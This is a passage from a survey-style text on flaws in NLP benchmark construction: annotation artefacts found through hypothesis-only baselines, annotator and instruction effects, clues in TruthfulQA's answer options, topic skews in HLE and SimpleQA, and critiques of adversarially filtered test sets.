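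More thorough checking can leave a test that is both hard and sound. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and discarded more than nine-tenths of them, keeping only the 444 that both relabelings confirmed as showing the labeled object and nothing else. The confirmed images were still hard: the 36 classifiers that had played no part in the selection averaged 44% accuracy on them, compared with 22% on the full group and 79% on ImageNet as a whole.

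## Experiments that hide part of the item or change the annotator

An item with a correct answer key is still a poor test if its wording gives the answer away. Such clues, known as annotation artefacts, are hard to spot by reading because each item looks fine by itself and the pattern appears only across thousands of them. Researchers therefore look for artefacts by hiding part of each item from a model, or by testing the model on items by writers whose work it did not train on.

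### Guessing the label without the premise

To run a partial-input baseline, researchers train and test a new model on only part of each item, which in NLI is usually the hypothesis. If a hypothesis-only model does much better than always giving the most common label, the hypotheses contain clues to the answer.

The classifier that labelled 67% of SNLI correctly in this way used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. On MultiNLI, Gururangan and colleagues got 53.9% for the genres in the training data and 52.3% for other genres. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 35%.

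Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, gave a neural network only the hypotheses from ten NLI datasets. It scored 69% on SNLI and 55% on MultiNLI, which was 35 and 20 percentage points better than always guessing the most common label. It clearly beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets. In SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. In five other datasets, people only labelled hypotheses that came from elsewhere, and the network did no better than the baseline on three of those and 5 to 7 points better on the other two.

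This suggests that writing to order produces many of the clues, but Poliak and colleagues found no general trend, partly because of one dataset that a program had converted from another task. The network gained 21 points on that dataset and beat the best published model, even though that model also had access to the premises. Many of the dataset's hypotheses describe something as, for example, "sentient". A model can guess from the meanings of the words that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. A high partial-input score can therefore come from knowledge of the world as well as from artefacts.

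### What gives the label away

The score alone does not reveal which clues a model used, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data, points out. Gururangan and colleagues looked for them by measuring how strongly each word goes with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is 1 if the word and the label are unrelated. If a third of all items are contradictions and a word appears only in contradictions, the fraction is 3. (They also adjusted the counts so that very rare words would not top the list.)

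The clues reflect quick ways of writing hypotheses. SNLI's photo captions mostly describe people doing things, so a worker can contradict almost any caption by writing that the person is asleep or that nobody is there. All 52 uses of "Nobody" that Poliak and colleagues counted were in contradictions. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs. Workers wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a detail that the caption neither confirms nor rules out, with words such as "tall", "sad" or "because". They wrote entailed hypotheses by making the caption vaguer, replacing "guitar" with "instrument" or an exact number with "some".

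Workers also made entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only the premise's words, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length is therefore also a clue to the label, since 60% of entailed hypotheses have at most seven words or punctuation marks, while the median neutral one has nine. Poliak and colleagues note that the task gave workers no guidance or reward for writing less obvious sentences.

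Banning a few words would not solve the problem. Each of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appears in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues. Deleting the easy items, as filters such as AFLite do, can also create new clues. If a builder removes every contradiction that contains "no", any remaining item with that word must have one of the other two labels.

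### Do models with the whole item use the clues?

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a clue exists, but a model that sees the whole item may not use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong, and running three full NLI models on both groups. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

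They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that explanation, but the hard items may also be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording. A model that used only the classifier's clues would have got almost none of the hard items right, so this model must have relied considerably on the premise.

A cleaner test changes one thing and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with using such altered items to check whether NLI models ignore the premise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* applies a similar test to models that judge where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. The test moves a clue to another place in the record of the attempt and leaves the error where it was, so the clue must be the cause of any change in the judge's answer.

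### Clues that a partial-input baseline misses

A baseline that fails does not prove that a dataset is clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by hiding the answers in SNLI items. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the two together gave the label:

| | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
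|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise contains A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise contains C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise contains E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains all three labels, so neither code word helps predict the label without the other. A model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis therefore cannot use the code, even though a model that sees both can get every item right without understanding any of the sentences.

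Feng and colleagues then looked for real clues of this kind in the original SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the items that had been too hard without the noun. One was the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera", where the answer is contradiction. The model could have learned this from similar training items, because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it. The researchers call this an artefact because the noun looks useless to a person, although knowing that people smile for photographs is arguably common sense.

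### Hypothesis-only scores on Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues expected that writing examples against a model would remove artefacts. To check this, they trained versions of RoBERTa without the premises. The first two columns of scores are for models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, fact-checking claims and Adversarial NLI, and the last column is for a model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI.

| Test set | Whole item | Hypothesis only | Hypothesis only, no training on Adversarial NLI |
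|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6% | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| MultiNLI (same genres) | 91.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 73.8% | 49.7% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 48.9% | 46.3% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 44.4% | 42.8% | 32.2% |

The last column shows that clues from the older datasets did not help on Adversarial NLI, where guessing would score 33%. This is expected, because the adversary models had trained on those datasets and the test sets contain only items those models got wrong.

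But the new hypotheses have their own clues. A model trained on the hypotheses alone scored 9 to 16 points above chance. Nie and colleagues call this slightly above chance and suggest that contradictions may still contain more negation. The clues are weaker than in SNLI and MultiNLI, and they weaken with each round.

In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa did barely better with the premise than without it. Nie and colleagues conclude that these rounds were too hard for the models of the time. A model could get 46.3% on round 2 from the hypotheses alone, so a score of 48.9% was hardly evidence of inference. Some recent models score well above that.

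### Telling writers apart

If writers have individual habits, a model might learn them. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this with BERT on three datasets whose creators had recorded who wrote each item: MultiNLI (380 writers) and two smaller sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science, 84 writers) and CommonsenseQA (132 writers).

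"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" (Geva et al., 2019) first added the writer's ID to each item. The ID should not help a model that answers from the content alone, but accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though that could be chance.

Next they trained BERT to predict who wrote each example from its text. It identified the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, and the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA with a score of 0.8. It did poorly on MultiNLI, with scores below 0.5.

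Finally, they tested BERT on writers whose items it had not trained on. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for each of five groups of OpenBookQA writers than on a random test set of the same size. The groups were tiny, however, and the 23-point drop comes from about 44 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

A drop in accuracy can also mean that a writer's questions are hard. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one writer's items into the training set, removed the same number of other items, and tested on the writer's remaining items. If the questions were just hard, training on a few of them should make little difference. Accuracy on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five of the most productive writers. This is the strongest evidence in the study that models learn something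 specific to a writer, although what they learn could include favourite topics as well as style. Accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and less dominated by a few writers.

Geva and colleagues recommend that nobody write items for both the training and test sets. Nie and colleagues partly followed this advice by reserving some workers for the test set of Adversarial NLI.

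### Patterns copied from the instructions

Different writers can also share a habit because they read the same instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) argue that the problem starts with the benchmark's creators, who show workers a handful of examples. The researchers took the instructions for 14 benchmarks, found the most common word pattern in each set of examples and searched for it in the finished data. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the collected items. In the duration section of MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, every example question contained "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. The workers could have asked "For how much time" or "What is the duration of" instead.

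The averages probably overstate the amount of copying. For several benchmarks, the pattern is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which is how many English questions begin. In MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, 14% of the examples had this pattern but about 40% of the items did, so most workers can't have got it from the examples. WinoGrande's pattern is a word such as "because" or "but" followed by "the", and sentences of that type usually need a connecting word.

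A control experiment by Parmar and colleagues gives better evidence. They used instructions without examples to collect new questions for MC-TACO and Quoref, another reading comprehension test. The usual patterns were much less common in these questions.

The researchers also trained models only on items with the pattern and tested them on items with and without it. On the six benchmarks where they tried two sizes of the language model T5, the smaller model scored about 9 points lower on items without the pattern than on items with it, and the larger model about 4 points lower. When they trained the models on all the items, the gaps shrank to about 5 points and 1 point, so part of the original gaps came from the narrow training data. The rest may exist only because items without the pattern are harder.

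### Writers who take shortcuts

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, recorded how people worked as well as what they wrote. They paid 73 Mechanical Turk workers to write 1,225 difficult four-option questions about Wikipedia passages, and logged the time and keystrokes for each. From these logs and the questions they calculated several signs of a mental shortcut:

- little time or typing
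- entering the correct answer before the wrong ones
- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage
- reusing the same phrasing from question to question
- copying text from the passage

Forty-nine of the workers also took cognitive reflection tests, which consist of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Their scores correlated moderately with the signs of shortcuts, and most strongly with a measure that combined several of these signs. The correlations make it more plausible that the signs reflect a way of thinking, but they can't prove what any one worker was doing.

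Overall, a RoBERTa model got 42% of the questions right without the passage and 59% without the question, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best on questions written by the workers who took the most shortcuts. Those questions more often needed only word matching and were more often invalid.

Malaviya and colleagues also trained models on questions by the third of workers who scored highest on the combined measure, and tested them on the other workers' questions. These models scored 83.4%, compared with 86.9% for models trained on randomly chosen workers. The other workers' questions were probably harder, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers found no simple cause for the shortcuts. Workers took about as many with long passages as with short ones, and about as many late in the job as early on.

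### Guessing TruthfulQA's answers without the questions

Experienced researchers leave clues too. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) intended TruthfulQA mainly for free-form answers, but they also released a multiple-choice version that lists each true answer with several false ones. To score it, they had the model rate each answer separately. Later testers often showed the model the whole list, so it could compare the options. For the question of whether water can be turned into wine, one option is "no" and the other three are different versions of "yes". If Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, so two of the "yes" options can't be the only correct answer.

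In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that two rules could get 79.6% of the answers right with the questions hidden. The first rule eliminates any option that implies another, and the second picks the odd one out. When a Gemini model applied the rules, it got about 67% right, while guessing would get 22%.

In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025), Evans, Chua and Lin released a repaired version that pairs each true answer with a single false one. The false answer expresses the misconception and, where possible, has a similar length and format to the true one. They argue that earlier scores are probably still valid, because nearly all models did better on the new version, while a model that exploited the extra options should have done better on the old one. However, guessing scores 50% with two options and about 20% with five, so a model that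 used the shortcut to some extent could still do better on the new version.

The repair removed the odd one out but left other clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the answer options from half of the questions and tested it on the options from the other half, without ever showing it the questions themselves. It picked the true answer 83% of the time.

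Much simpler methods also work. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a basic classifier gets 68.9% right using six features of each answer, such as its length, how much it hedges and whether it opens with a negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This may be hard to avoid in a test of misconceptions, because the true answer is often that the thing in the question does not happen.

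The same project includes a test of whether trained models use these clues. In its 131 new questions, the false answer had the features typical of true ones. A small Llama model trained on TruthfulQA classified only 26.7% correctly, far below chance, so it had learned the clues. Models that answer the questions without such training may not use the clues.

The researchers then removed pairs of answers until the six features were almost useless, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs. Fourteen models ranked in a similar order on this smaller set and the full one (a rank correlation of 0.92), and the Llama model scored 45% on the 131 questions after training on the smaller set. Other clues may remain, though. An earlier attempt to clean HellaSwag produced a subset called GoldenSwag, whose answers were harder for an untrained model to guess without the context. But when Chandak and colleagues trained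 their model on the endings alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the full HellaSwag.

### When language models write the items

Hypotheses written by language models can reveal their labels even more than those written by crowdworkers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models SNLI's original instructions and a third of the captions in its training set. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 86% on those by Mistral 7B, 91% on those by Llama 2 and 96% on those by GPT-4, compared with 72% on the same number of human hypotheses.

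The models used many of the same shortcuts as human annotators, but more often. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of the total if the three labels were equally common. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses labeled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, a higher share than for human ones. Mistral's contradictions often contained "sitting" and "couch", both from the sample contradiction in the instructions, "The pets are sitting on a couch". These models are from 2023 and their output was unfiltered, so newer ones with better prompts might do better.

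Chandak and colleagues found a similar problem in more recent tests. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers. When shown only the options, their model answered 39% of MMLU questions correctly, where chance is 25%, and 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, where chance is 10%. It answered 61% correctly on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model.

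Chandak and colleagues suggest leaving out the answer options. The tested model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the correct answer. They compared this method with a program that checks answers exactly, using difficult competition problems from the MATH dataset. Agreement was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, even when the checker was a very small model. Multiple-choice grading of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit when a model could pick the right option but not work out the answer.

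## What writers choose to ask

Writers decide what an item is about and what a reader must know to answer it, so an item can reflect its writer even when its wording doesn't give away the answer. To study these choices, researchers sort finished items by content or ask the writers how they worked.

### The kinds of reasoning in Adversarial NLI

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) tagged all 3,200 development items of Adversarial NLI by the reasoning they require. One expert spent several hundred hours applying the 40 tags. An item could have several tags, but only ones that helped to decide the answer. In one item, the premise describes a German industrialist as one of the first people to warn the Allies about the Holocaust, and the hypothesis calls him the only one. The expert tagged this contradiction as involving both numbers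 and a trick.

| Kind of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge or judging what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inference, such as negation, comparison and word meaning | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Tricks, such as wordplay, reordered phrases and implied meanings | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
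| Reference, including names and family relationships | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

A second expert tagged 200 of the items. The two experts agreed on 92% of decisions about the broad kinds and 75% of those about narrower ones. Williams and colleagues put chance agreement at 50%, but it is higher for less common tags. For example, two people who each apply a tag to a random fifth of the items would agree 68% of the time. The broad kinds are therefore fairly reliable and the narrower ones less so.

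Williams and colleagues expected that the kinds of items that fooled one model would become rarer once the next model was trained on them. The share of items about numbers did halve by round 3.

But round 3 also introduced new kinds of text, and these seem to explain the drop. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of the items based on Wikipedia, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to guides and 3.5% for fiction. The Wikipedia figure covers all three rounds, yet it matches the average for rounds 1 and 2, when every passage came from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia items in round 3 must therefore have involved numbers about as often as before, even after two rounds of retraining. Names also became much less common in round 3, which Williams and colleagues attribute to the new texts.

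Basic inference rose by nearly 10 points between rounds 1 and 2, which is better evidence that the adversary affects content. The rise is too large to be chance, and the passages came from Wikipedia in both rounds. However, workers in round 2 also had twice as many attempts per passage, and some had more practice.

The table also can't show whether writing against a model produced unusual items. About 60% of the items need outside knowledge or a judgement of plausibility, but the same might be true of items that similar workers would have written about the same passages without a model. To find out, the same experts would need to tag a set of such items. *Beat the AI* comes closer to this test because its three sets differed only in the adversary, and workers wrote far more comparison questions against the weakest model.

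### Three writers describe their attempts

Tags describe only the questions that were kept, but writers can also report what they tried and abandoned. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions for the DADC contest on Dynabench. All three have postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. They meant each question to fool a strong reading model, and its answer had to be a phrase from a given passage.

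The writers agreed with the platform that the model had answered 45 questions incorrectly. They thought it had also been wrong on 10 others, which the platform marked correct because the model's answers shared enough words with theirs. One of these questions asked what a film producer was working on. The answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model named the original film and the platform accepted it.

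A writer working alone needed about 26 minutes for each question that fooled the model. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time, and groups of three needed 74. The writers also rated how confident they were that each question would fool the model. Even among experts who had worked together, these ratings correlated only weakly to moderately, and this disagreement may be why the groups spent so long debating.

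The writers improved with practice. In the sessions with one writer, the success rate rose from zero to 44%, 50% and finally 61%. The writers learned that the model handled names and dates well but often failed when a question asked for both "what" and "why", or drew on several parts of the passage. They also found that it tended to give short answers, so they asked for full ones. When they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot, the model answered "South Pacific Ocean" and left out the mysterious island, which is more a lack of detail than a failure to understand the passage.

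The writers' knowledge also affected their results. They fooled the model with all 4 of their science questions and 5 of 7 on literature, but only 8 of 23 on sports. They were more familiar with science and music than with sports, though they also found narrative passages easier to work with than lists of facts, and the numbers are small. They skipped passages they thought were hopeless and kept no record of them, so a content analysis of the 100 questions would miss part of the selection.

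Many of the successful questions were unnatural. One begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". Romero Diaz and colleagues suggest that platforms should score questions for naturalness, because otherwise writers have little reason to ask what real users would ask.

### Linguists who steered the writers

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested whether experts could steer writers away from their habits. Three separate groups of crowdworkers wrote NLI hypotheses about passages from *Slate* magazine over five rounds, each lasting a week. The first group got ordinary instructions. After each round, linguists examined what the second group had written and changed its task for the next round. The third group got the same treatment and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom. No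 group wrote against a model, but the study has the comparison set that the analysis of Adversarial NLI lacks.

For each label, the linguists banned the five to seven words that most strongly gave it away. They also offered bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges, such as using no important word from the premise or relying on background knowledge.

Workers attempted the challenges in 29% of items in the second group and 21% in the third. Parrish and colleagues report that concrete challenges were more popular than abstract ones, but this was not always the case. In the second group, 33% attempted the background-knowledge challenge and 23% tried replacing a word with a more general or specific one. More than half of the workers in these two groups said they would have done more challenges for higher pay.

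The steering changed the items. In the final tests, a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 87% on the ordinary group's items, 82% on the second group's and 84% on the third's. Models given only the hypotheses also did worse on the steered items, so these contained fewer annotation artefacts. Annotators agreed slightly less on them too, which could mean they were harder or more ambiguous, though the test included only items with a majority label.

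The linguists fixed the problems they looked for, but training on the items they steered didn't make models better at MultiNLI or Adversarial NLI. Their work raised the cost of an item by 31%, or 59% with the chatroom, though the chatroom had no measurable effect on the data.

### Mathematics for prizes, absurd mistakes for shock

The experts who wrote Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) chose their own topics, and the result leans heavily toward mathematics:

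| Subject | Share of HLE |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% |
| Physics | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% |
| Chemistry | 7% |
| Engineering | 4% |
| Other | 9% |

Because of these weights, a 20-point improvement in mathematics alone raises a model's headline score by about 8 points, while the same improvement in the humanities and social sciences alone raises it by less than 2.

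Part of the imbalance was deliberate. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes an emphasis on "world-class mathematics problems" meant to test reasoning that is useful in many fields. The submission rules probably added to the imbalance. The organisers required clear English and short, checkable answers, and banned open-ended questions and subjective interpretations. A mathematician can often meet these conditions with a hard problem whose answer is one number, but they exclude a historian's hardest questions if those are about how to interpret an event.

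The rewards may have mattered too. Prizes and co-authorship attracted academics, who had reason to submit questions that they could write quickly and that the models would fail. But the final mix of subjects isn't enough to separate these causes. Comparing the mix among all logged attempts with the mix among those that passed the failure screen would help. If mathematics made up 41% of all attempts, recruitment and the rules caused the imbalance. If its share grew at the screen, the models' weaknesses contributed.

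Humanity's First Exam reflects almost the opposite preference. HLE's questions typically require graduate-level expertise, while Kelly and colleagues wanted easy questions that a model would look absurd for failing. They started from viral posts, so social media users helped decide what the exam covers. It has 13 families of prompts about following constraints, two about cause and effect, and none about analogies, although these were among the skills originally identified. Perhaps models rarely fail simple analogies, or such failures aren't shocking enough. Neither exam tries to sample routine professional work, which falls between the two in difficulty.

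### Colombian towns and other people's questions

A single writer can noticeably affect even a large benchmark. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* lists diverse topics among SimpleQA's strengths. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) went through all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, found 117 about when a Colombian municipality was founded, and traced them to one contributor.

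These questions make up 2.7% of the test, so they can change a model's score by at most 2.7 points. They have a larger effect on how international the test looks. Questions about the Global South make up 8.4% of SimpleQA, but only 5.4% without the 128 questions about Colombia. Zahra and colleagues attribute these questions to the contributor's preoccupation with founding dates. Another possible explanation is that SimpleQA required questions that a model got wrong at least once, and a list of obscure dates is an easy source of them.

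Zahra and colleagues' broader claim, that the test is culturally narrow, rests on weaker evidence. Two raters scored the questions on six dimensions, and even after they discussed their disagreements, their agreement on two dimensions was below chance. The researchers also wrote 50 comparison questions about subjects such as oral traditions and community knowledge, which scored much better. But they designed these questions to score well, so the results don't show how an ordinary set of factual questions would score.

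Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, tried to connect such patterns to the people who produced them. They read the papers for 30 popular benchmarks, including HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, and analyzed the people and places named in 20 of the datasets. They found imbalances in gender, religion and geography. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites their work as evidence that benchmarks reflect the priorities of their creators, who were mostly at elite Western institutions. But only half of the papers gave criteria for choosing annotators, and most gave too little information about them to link imbalances to individuals. Many of the questions also came from Wikipedia, which has far more biographies of men than of women, so question writers with no preference of their own would still produce an imbalance.

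Benchmark builders can choose the topics themselves instead of leaving the choice to question writers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) based its factual questions on subjects that many users had shown interest in, then kept only the questions that were hard for models. The finished set may therefore no longer match what users ask.

Builders can also recruit different writers. For *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese wrote 1,055 questions that at least three of five leading models failed. In one, the model must find flight dates that would allow two full weekends in Cancún around the Día de la Candelaria, a holiday in February. Another involves *viager*, a French arrangement for buying a house from someone who continues to live there. Such questions would be unlikely in a test translated from English, though the builders had also asked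 for questions about wordplay, traditions and local mathematics.

Native speakers also translated the tradition and mathematics questions into English. Models scored about 10 points higher in English on the mathematics questions, but about the same on the tradition questions. Fabbri and colleagues think models can recall some cultural facts more easily in English. The screen may also have contributed to the higher English scores, because it selected questions that models had failed in the original language, not in English.

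### Whose judgements the answers match

Writers and labellers also decide what counts as correct. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared the labels in two datasets with the judgements of 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries. One of the datasets was Dynahate, a set of hate speech data that trained analysts wrote to fool a model on Dynabench. Volunteers judged 300 of its items, and the researchers measured how closely each demographic group's average ratings matched the original labels.

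Dynahate's labels had a correlation of 0.70 with the judgements of native English speakers and 0.46 with those of other volunteers. The correlation was 0.69 for White volunteers, 0.56 for Black volunteers and 0.43 for Latino volunteers. Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets tend to match the people who labelled them. Dynahate's annotators were mostly young, White, British and female, although its labels matched men's judgements slightly better than women's (0.65 and 0.63).

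Some of these gaps come from group size. Native speakers gave about 12 ratings per item and the others about 3, and averaging more ratings reduces noise. By the standard formula for averaging raters, native speakers' correlation would fall from 0.70 to about 0.62 if they had given as few ratings as the others, which leaves a gap of 0.16 that group size does not explain. For the smallest groups, noise could account for nearly all of the difference. Volunteers from Latin America gave only 65 ratings in total and had a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.70 for English-speaking countries. With one rating per item, the figure for English-speaking countries would be about 0.47.

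People's backgrounds are also especially likely to affect how they judge hate speech. Santy and colleagues warn that their method may not work as well for NLI, where volunteers would need much more explanation of the task before their labels were comparable to the original ones.

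## Controlled comparisons of adversarial and ordinary construction

Adversarial NLI used an adversary and SNLI didn't, but the two also differ in their passages, instructions, pay and writers, so a gap between a model's scores on them doesn't show how much the adversary contributed. To measure that, researchers have to change only the adversary. Some have compared test sets this way to see whether the adversary affects which models score well. Others have compared training sets to see what a model learns from items that people wrote to fool a model.

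### Filtering the same tests with 18 adversaries

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used AFLite to filter the evaluation items of four datasets: MultiNLI, SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They repeated the filtering with each of 18 models as the adversary, ranging from a tiny model related to BERT to large versions of DeBERTa, one of the best models of the time. Then they tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

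The adversary and the tested model were kept separate, even when both had the same name. The adversary was trained on a small sample of the training items (10% for the NLI datasets), while the tested model was trained separately on the full set. Their main overlap was pretraining, the general training on text that comes before training on any particular task.

Filtering with stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. On the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA also became harder, but most models stayed well above chance on them.

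The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, especially on the two NLI datasets, MultiNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filter may favor some models for reasons unrelated to ability, or that it may leave so many items on which models do no better than guessing that their order is due to chance. Chance probably explains much of the instability on MultiNLI and SNLI, where all 18 models scored within about ten points of each other under the strongest filters. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

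When the tested model and the adversary had the same pretraining, nearly every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and none rose on any of the four datasets. The falls look larger than they are, because the top six models were within 1.2 points of one another on the full MultiNLI set, and a small loss of accuracy could move a model down several places. But if chance were the only cause, some models would have risen.

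Labellers also agreed less on the items that remained after filtering with stronger adversaries. Five people had labelled each NLI item, and on the full MultiNLI set an average of 88.5% of the labels matched the answer key. That average fell to 79.8% after filtering with BERT-Large and 73.2% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa. The lowest possible value is 60%, since at least three of the five had to agree for an item to have a key. At 73.2%, the labellers must have disagreed on at least two-thirds of the remaining items. The items that AFLite removed in its first round had about 91% agreement, whichever adversary it used.

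Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Disagreement can't be the whole reason for the low scores, though. A typical labeller still matched the key on 73% of the items, and the best model on no more than 45%. (The labellers had some advantage, because their own votes helped to set the key.)

### Scoring below chance

Phang and colleagues could repeat filtering with 18 adversaries, but paying people to write a new dataset against each model would have been too expensive. To study model-in-the-loop writing, they therefore had to use Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, which together cover only a few adversaries.

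When the same models were trained on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested on Adversarial NLI, about half scored at chance on round 1, where the adversary was BERT-Large, and the stronger half scored clearly above chance. On rounds 2 and 3, where the adversaries were RoBERTa-Large models, most scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large itself scored markedly below chance.

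A model that only lacked skill would score at about chance. This copy of RoBERTa was not the one used to build the dataset, so the disadvantage carried over from one trained copy to another.

AdversarialQA also became harder for all the models as its adversary got stronger, and the better models still tended to score higher. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about adversarial writing from these results, since only two of the adversaries, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among their 18 models. They advise against using an adversary's own score to show how hard a benchmark is.

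### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl had already argued that an adversarially constructed test rewards models that are "different without being better". A new model can do well on it by making fewer errors than the adversary or just different ones, because the items that would expose the new errors are not in the test.

Suppose a fair test has 1,000 ordinary items, and a builder keeps the 100 that model A gets wrong. The figures in this table are invented.

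| Model | Errors on all 1,000 items | Accuracy on all items | Errors on the 100 items that A fails | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 90% | 50 | 50% |
| C | 150 | 85% | 30 | 70% |

Model C is the worst of the three, but it comes first on the screened test because its mistakes overlap least with A's. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could aim for this result, for example by pretraining a model only on text that the adversary never saw.

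In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls such distortions ranking artefacts, meaning predictable differences in the rankings that do not come from ability. The drops that Phang and colleagues observed are the best evidence that these artefacts occur in practice.

The deeper objection is that making a test harder doesn't make it a better measure of the skill it is named after. Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to meet four conditions:

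- A good score should mean that the model can do the task reliably.
- The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
- The test should be large or hard enough to detect real differences between models.
- It should not reward harmful social biases.

Selecting items that a model fails helps with the third condition but not the others. It may work against the first by dropping skills the adversary can already handle, and against the second by favoring disputed items. It also guarantees low scores, which can make the test look sound even when it isn't.

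Their alternative is to write ordinary items more carefully, check them thoroughly and collect more of them. They estimate that an NLI test of 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even with fast workers earning $15 an hour. In the talk, Bowman says smaller tests can be enough if the items are hard. Another suggestion is to write items that trick unqualified people instead of a model.

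Neither work rejects adversarial methods entirely. Bowman considers them promising for training models, studying their weaknesses and comparing the robustness of a known group of models. For such comparisons, Bowman and Dahl propose competitions in which people try to fool each of several models and the organisers compare how hard each was to fool. This avoids the problem in the table, because every model faces writers looking for its own mistakes.

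### When low scores become claims about models

Some researchers take a low score on an adversarial test as a measure of what models can do. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, treats this as one way researchers greatly understate how capable the best systems are.

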